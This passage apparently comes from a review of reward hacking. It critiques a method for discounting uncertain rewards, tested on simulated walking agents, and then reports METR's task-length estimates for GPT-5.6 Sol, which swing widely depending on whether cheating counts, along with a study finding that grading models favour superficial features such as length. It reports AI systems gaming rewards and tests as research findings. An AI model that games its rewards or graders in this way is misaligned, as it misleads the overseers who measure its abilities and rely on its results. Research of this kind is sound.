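In two simulated walking tasks, the method's returns stayed near those of a reference policy trained with a penalty for jerky joint movements. Other agents' returns rose to about three times that level in one task. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, but faster walking would also raise returns, so the returns alone don't establish exploitation.

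Singha also proves that learning converges, but for a different rule, in which a fixed weight reduces the reward at each step. The formula above reduces the whole estimated value, and its weight changes as the estimates do. In any case, convergence doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well.

A more basic problem is that a reward can be wrong without being uncertain. Average speed and the height of a point on a brick are exact measurements, so an agent with enough experience would be confident of the reward for stopping on the ramp or flipping the brick. Human ratings would help only if the raters disagreed. If all three gave the same low rating to a car stopped on the ramp, σ_h would be zero and the formula would not discount the reward. Using the average of the ratings as well as their spread would avoid this problem.

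Singha acknowledges that real people's feedback differs from simulated noise, and that training with the method takes two to three times as much compute. The method may still be useful for rewards learned from limited data, where disagreement can be a sign of too little evidence. The experiments so far don't show that it prevents reward hacking in a realistic task.

### Frontier language models

Reward hacking still affects the most capable language models and makes their abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In June 2026 it estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, but said neither estimate was robust. The graders used in training also have faults. *Flattery, Fluff,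 and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer, such as length, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained grading models and −0.12 with those of people. Further training on examples that isolated these features reduced the disagreement with people by an average of 6.9%.
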